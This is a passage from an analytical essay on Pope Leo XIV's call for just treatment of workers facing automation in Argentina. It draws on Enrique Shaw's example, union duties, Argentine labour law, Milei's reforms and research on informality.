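Leo's model employer was Enrique Shaw, who was born in Paris in 1921 (Catholic News Agency, 2025). Shaw served as a naval officer before going into business, and rose to run Rigolleau, a large Argentine glassmaker. In 1952 he founded an association of Christian business leaders. Juan Perón's government jailed him in 1955, during its quarrel with the Church.

Leo gave his fullest account of what he admires in Shaw in a message to Argentine manufacturers in November 2025. He wrote that Shaw promoted fair wages, encouraged training, looked after his workers' health and helped their families, and that he considered profitability important for sustaining a humane company, but not an absolute (Leo XIV, 2025, *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants*). Leo presented Shaw as an example of a wider vision, based on *Rerum novarum*, in which people also judge a business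 by how far it contributes to human development, social cohesion and care for creation. Leo mentioned Shaw's imprisonment without naming Perón, to whose movement most Argentine union leaders still belong.

Leo left out the episode in Shaw's life most relevant to automation. According to Shaw's biographers, the American company Corning Glass took control of Rigolleau around 1961 and wanted to dismiss about 1,200 workers. Shaw, who was already dying of cancer, opposed the dismissals and drew up a plan to keep the workers until business recovered.

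That plan made sense in a slump because orders come back. Software that processes insurance claims will still be in use after the economy recovers, so an employer who copied Shaw would have to find his clerks different work rather than wait. So the training programmes are a better precedent than the rescue.

Leo also wrote that Shaw's life shows economic efficiency and fidelity to the Gospel "are not mutually exclusive". One life is enough to show that, but not how often a generous firm survives against a harsher competitor. Tariffs protected Argentine manufacturers from foreign rivals in the 1950s, so Shaw could be generous more easily than many employers can now.

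### Unions

Leo asked the unions to defend people who have no voice, resist treating work as a commodity, and go to precarious, informal and excluded workers. The last request comes from his predecessor, Francis, who wanted every union "to be re-born each day at the peripheries", as Leo reminded a group of American union leaders in October 2025 (Holy See, 2025).

Argentine unions have a financial reason to stay away from the peripheries. Employers deduct members' dues from their wages, and payroll contributions pay for the union-run health funds. A seamstress who works off the books brings in neither. A union that helps her get registered gains a member, but one that helps a self-employed *cartonero* may never recover the cost. So Leo was asking union members to spend money on outsiders, much as he was asking shareholders to.

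Some informal workers have organised themselves instead. Couriers for delivery apps in Buenos Aires formed a union in 2018, and several of its leaders then had their accounts blocked. A labour judge ordered the delivery company Rappi to reopen three of them in March 2019, but an appeals court reversed the order a few months later. A large confederation could have given the couriers lawyers and money, which is probably the most useful help it can offer non-members.

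### Negotiating over machines

Two months before the speech, on 12 September 2026, Leo received union presidents and heads of employers' chambers from across the Americas at the Vatican. In *Participants at the ‘Fratelli tutti’* (2026), he told them that the decisive question about technology was what kind of humanity they wanted to build and what place each person would have in it, not simply whether to accept or reject particular tools. He said that no institution could manage this alone.

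According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV reclama ante empresarios, sindicatos y organismos internacionales un desarrollo* (2026), Leo warned that social dialogue must do more than avoid conflict or collect different opinions, and must continue when interests clash. Canales (2026), in *León XIV reclama una responsabilidad compartida*, described this as a call for negotiation, so that progress preserves the dignity of work and protects the weakest.

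Before Leo's warning in November, the CGT, Argentina's main union confederation, had told him that it was worried about technology's effect on jobs, as iProfesional's *La CGT se reunió con León XIV y le planteó la situación* (2026) reports.

Some measures on automation follow fairly directly from what Leo has written, though he has not drafted a law. Others only illustrate how a country might apply his writing.

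| Measure | What Leo or the encyclical names | What is only an illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Dialogue and negotiation between employers, workers and public bodies | A legal duty to consult staff before installing an AI system |
| Retraining | Investment in "accessible education and retraining" (paragraph 169) | A paid course, or a right to another post in the same firm |
| Automated dismissal | Clear rules, transparency and recourse where data help decide access to jobs (paragraph 171) | A ban on dismissal by software alone |
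| Shared gains | Fair redistribution of opportunities; an economy that serves people | A fixed share of the savings for the workers affected |

In paragraph 179, Leo also asks companies to check the social impact of business models built on data. That could support assessing the social impact of automation before a firm adopts it, although the paragraph is about forced labour and hidden exploitation in supply chains.

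Suppose an insurer in Córdoba has twenty claims clerks, each earning a million pesos a month. A program that costs three million pesos a month could do half their work. If the insurer dismisses ten clerks, it saves ten million a month in wages, or seven million after paying for the program.

*Consultation* would happen before the purchase. The clerks might point out that the program can't handle flood claims, or that four of them will retire within two years. German employers have to reach an agreement with the works council, an elected body of employees, before installing technology that can monitor staff. Giving workers a say in larger decisions doesn't seem to reduce investment, at least in Germany, where Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) found that companies required to give workers seats on the supervisory board invested no less than similar companies without that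 requirement.

Half the gain, 3.5 million pesos a month, would keep three or four of the ten clerks on full pay or give all ten about a third of their old salary while they trained. If Leo wants nobody to bear the loss, the state would have to add money or the insurer would have to give up most of its gain, in which case the insurer might not buy the program.

Retraining has a mixed record. María Laura Alzúa, Guillermo Cruces and Carolina Lopez (2016) studied a programme in Córdoba that offered courses and an internship to poor young applicants chosen by lottery. After a year and a half, those chosen were about eight percentage points more likely than the other applicants to have a formal job, though the advantage later faded. Courses can help people find work but don't create jobs.

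### What Argentine law already requires

Argentine employers may dismiss someone without giving a reason if they pay compensation. The labour contract law of 1974 sets the basic amount at one month's pay for each year of service. If each of the ten clerks had been there for ten years, the insurer would owe them 100 million pesos in total and would recover it from its savings in a little over fourteen months. If each had been there for one year, it would recover the money in about six weeks.

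Compensation therefore delays automation for long-serving staff but barely affects it for new ones. It gives nothing to people the insurer would have hired and now won't. The evidence from rich countries points mainly to lower hiring of young people, so stronger protection against dismissal would miss much of the harm. It might also add to the harm by making new employees riskier to hire.

The law of 1974 applies whatever the reason for dismissal, but Argentina also has rules that bear more directly on machines.

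- An employment law of 1991 provides for talks under the labour ministry before mass dismissals for economic or *technological* reasons. They apply above a threshold that falls from 15% of the workforce in smaller firms to 5% in the largest. Firms often avoid them by paying full compensation and giving no reason.
- The collective bargaining law, as Congress amended it in 2004, makes employers who negotiate at company level disclose planned technological changes. This comes close to consultation, though an employer who has no company-level talks has nothing to disclose.
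- The data protection law of 2000 says that a court or public authority may not base a judgement of someone's conduct solely on automated profiling. It doesn't extend that limit to private employers, so it wouldn't help a courier whose account an app has closed.
- Article 14 bis of the constitution promises workers a share in company profits, with "control of production and collaboration in the management". Congress has never passed a general law to carry this out. A 2010 bill by the union lawyer and deputy Héctor Recalde, which would have given workers a tenth of profits, went nowhere.

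The profit-sharing clause is more radical than anything Leo asked for in Buenos Aires. It has been in the constitution since 1957.

Milei has moved the law in the other direction. His first big reform package, in July 2024, lengthened the trial period to six months, or longer in small firms, and abolished the fines for failing to register workers. In February 2026 Congress passed a broader labour reform. It excludes some pay from the calculation of compensation, sets up funds that employers pay into in advance to cover that compensation, and treats app couriers and drivers as independent providers. The CGT challenged the reform in court.

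Argentina apparently has no general law on AI. The previous government issued non-binding guidelines for public bodies in 2023, and members of Congress have since introduced many bills. Some are modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which treats software for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Under current Argentine law, a private employer who lets a program choose whom to dismiss mainly has to worry about discrimination claims and the cost of compensation.

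### How the audience responded

The unions welcomed the speech. El Retrato de Hoy's *Nos sentimos representados* ("We feel represented", 2026) takes its title from union leaders' reaction and reports that the speech made an impression on leaders from every faction. CTA-T, a smaller confederation, called it a historic day and stressed that Leo had defended unions against the commodification of labour.

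The CGT issued a statement the next day listing seven points on which its principles agree with the Church's and asking for talks between the state, employers and workers, according to Perfil's *La CGT respaldó el mensaje de León XIV y señaló siete coincidencias* (2026). It also called for wages, employment and production to recover, iProfesional's *La CGT respaldó el mensaje de León XIV y reclamó recuperar salarios* (2026) reports. But Leo had also given the unions a job to do in his speech, and listing agreements is a comfortable way to respond. Higher wages would mostly help people who already have an employer, and organising those who don't is the harder task.

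Longy (2026), in *El mensaje del Papa revitalizó a la CGT, pero no hay paro*, found that the speech had reinvigorated the CGT union confederation but that no strike was in sight. That fits Leo's request for dialogue and his statement that work is not an instrument of conflict.

Longy also wrote that the speech made business leaders and government officials uncomfortable. El Ágora Digital's *El Papa reivindicó la justicia social y complicó la maniobra de LLA* (2026) said that the speech had disrupted an attempt by La Libertad Avanza, Milei's party, to claim Leo's message for itself. These are journalists' descriptions of other people's feelings and motives, so they are weaker evidence than statements from those people would be. Neither the government nor the main business chambers seem to have publicly answered the requests point by point.

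Individual employers did respond. Gorodisch and Grobocopatel signed the joint call for concrete action a week later, alongside leaders of the CGT and UTEP, the popular-economy workers' union. Getting company owners to sign with them was a modest gain for UTEP's members, who have no employer to bargain with, but signing commits nobody to consult staff or share savings.

### Do labour rules cause informality?

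Milei's supporters object to most of these requests. They say Argentina already protects jobs so heavily that employers avoid creating formal ones, and that a duty to consult, retrain and share gains would make this worse. For example, a bakery owner with three employees fears a lawsuit more than the compensation itself, because a single ruling against him can close the shop. So he hires a fourth worker off the books or not at all.

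Research gives this some support. Guillermo Mondino and Silvia Montoya (2004) studied Argentine manufacturers and found that higher dismissal costs reduced employment. Juan Carlos Botero and colleagues (2004) compared 85 countries and found that those with heavier labour regulation tended to have larger unofficial economies and higher youth unemployment. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the rules caused these outcomes, but it is consistent with what Milei's supporters expect.

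Argentina's own experiments with looser rules are less encouraging. In the 1990s governments allowed more temporary contracts and cut employers' payroll contributions. Hugo Hopenhayn (2001) found that the temporary contracts and trial periods increased hiring but also made workers much more likely to lose their jobs in the first few months. Guillermo Cruces, Sebastian Galiani and Susana Kidyba (2010) compared areas where contribution rates changed by different amounts and found that part of the cut went to higher wages, with no significant effect on employment. The share of employees working off the books rose through the decade and reached nearly half in 2003, after the economic collapse. It then fell to about a third by the early 2010s, while governments were making dismissal more expensive.

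A deep recession raised informality at the end of the first period and rapid growth lowered it in the second, so neither period shows whether the rules had an effect. Lucas Ronconi (2010) found that more labour inspectors led more employers to obey the law, which suggests that enforcement also matters.

Construction is a better test because its workers have had a separate system for decades. Their employers pay into a fund each month and owe no further compensation when a job ends, which is close to what the 2026 reform offers other industries. If the cost of dismissal were the main cause of informality, construction workers would be among the most likely in the country to be formally employed, but they are among the least likely. Projects are short, many firms are tiny and inspectors rarely visit, and the fund doesn't change those conditions.

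The reforms since 2024 haven't reduced informality so far either. INDEC's rate rose slightly in the year to mid-2025, after Argentina abolished the fines for unregistered work. This isn't a clean test of the theory, because a year is short and abolishing the fines removed a reason to register workers as well as a fear of hiring them. The 2026 reform is too recent to judge.

The evidence partly supports the objection. Dismissal costs probably discourage some formal hiring, especially in small firms, but cutting them has not brought most informal workers into formal jobs. This is a reason for rules on automation to put the heaviest duties on large companies. An insurer can afford to consult its clerks and explain a dismissal, but a bakery shouldn't need a lawyer to buy a till that uses some AI. The encyclical allows for this in paragraph 181, where Leo asks for institutions "capable of regulating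 without stifling".
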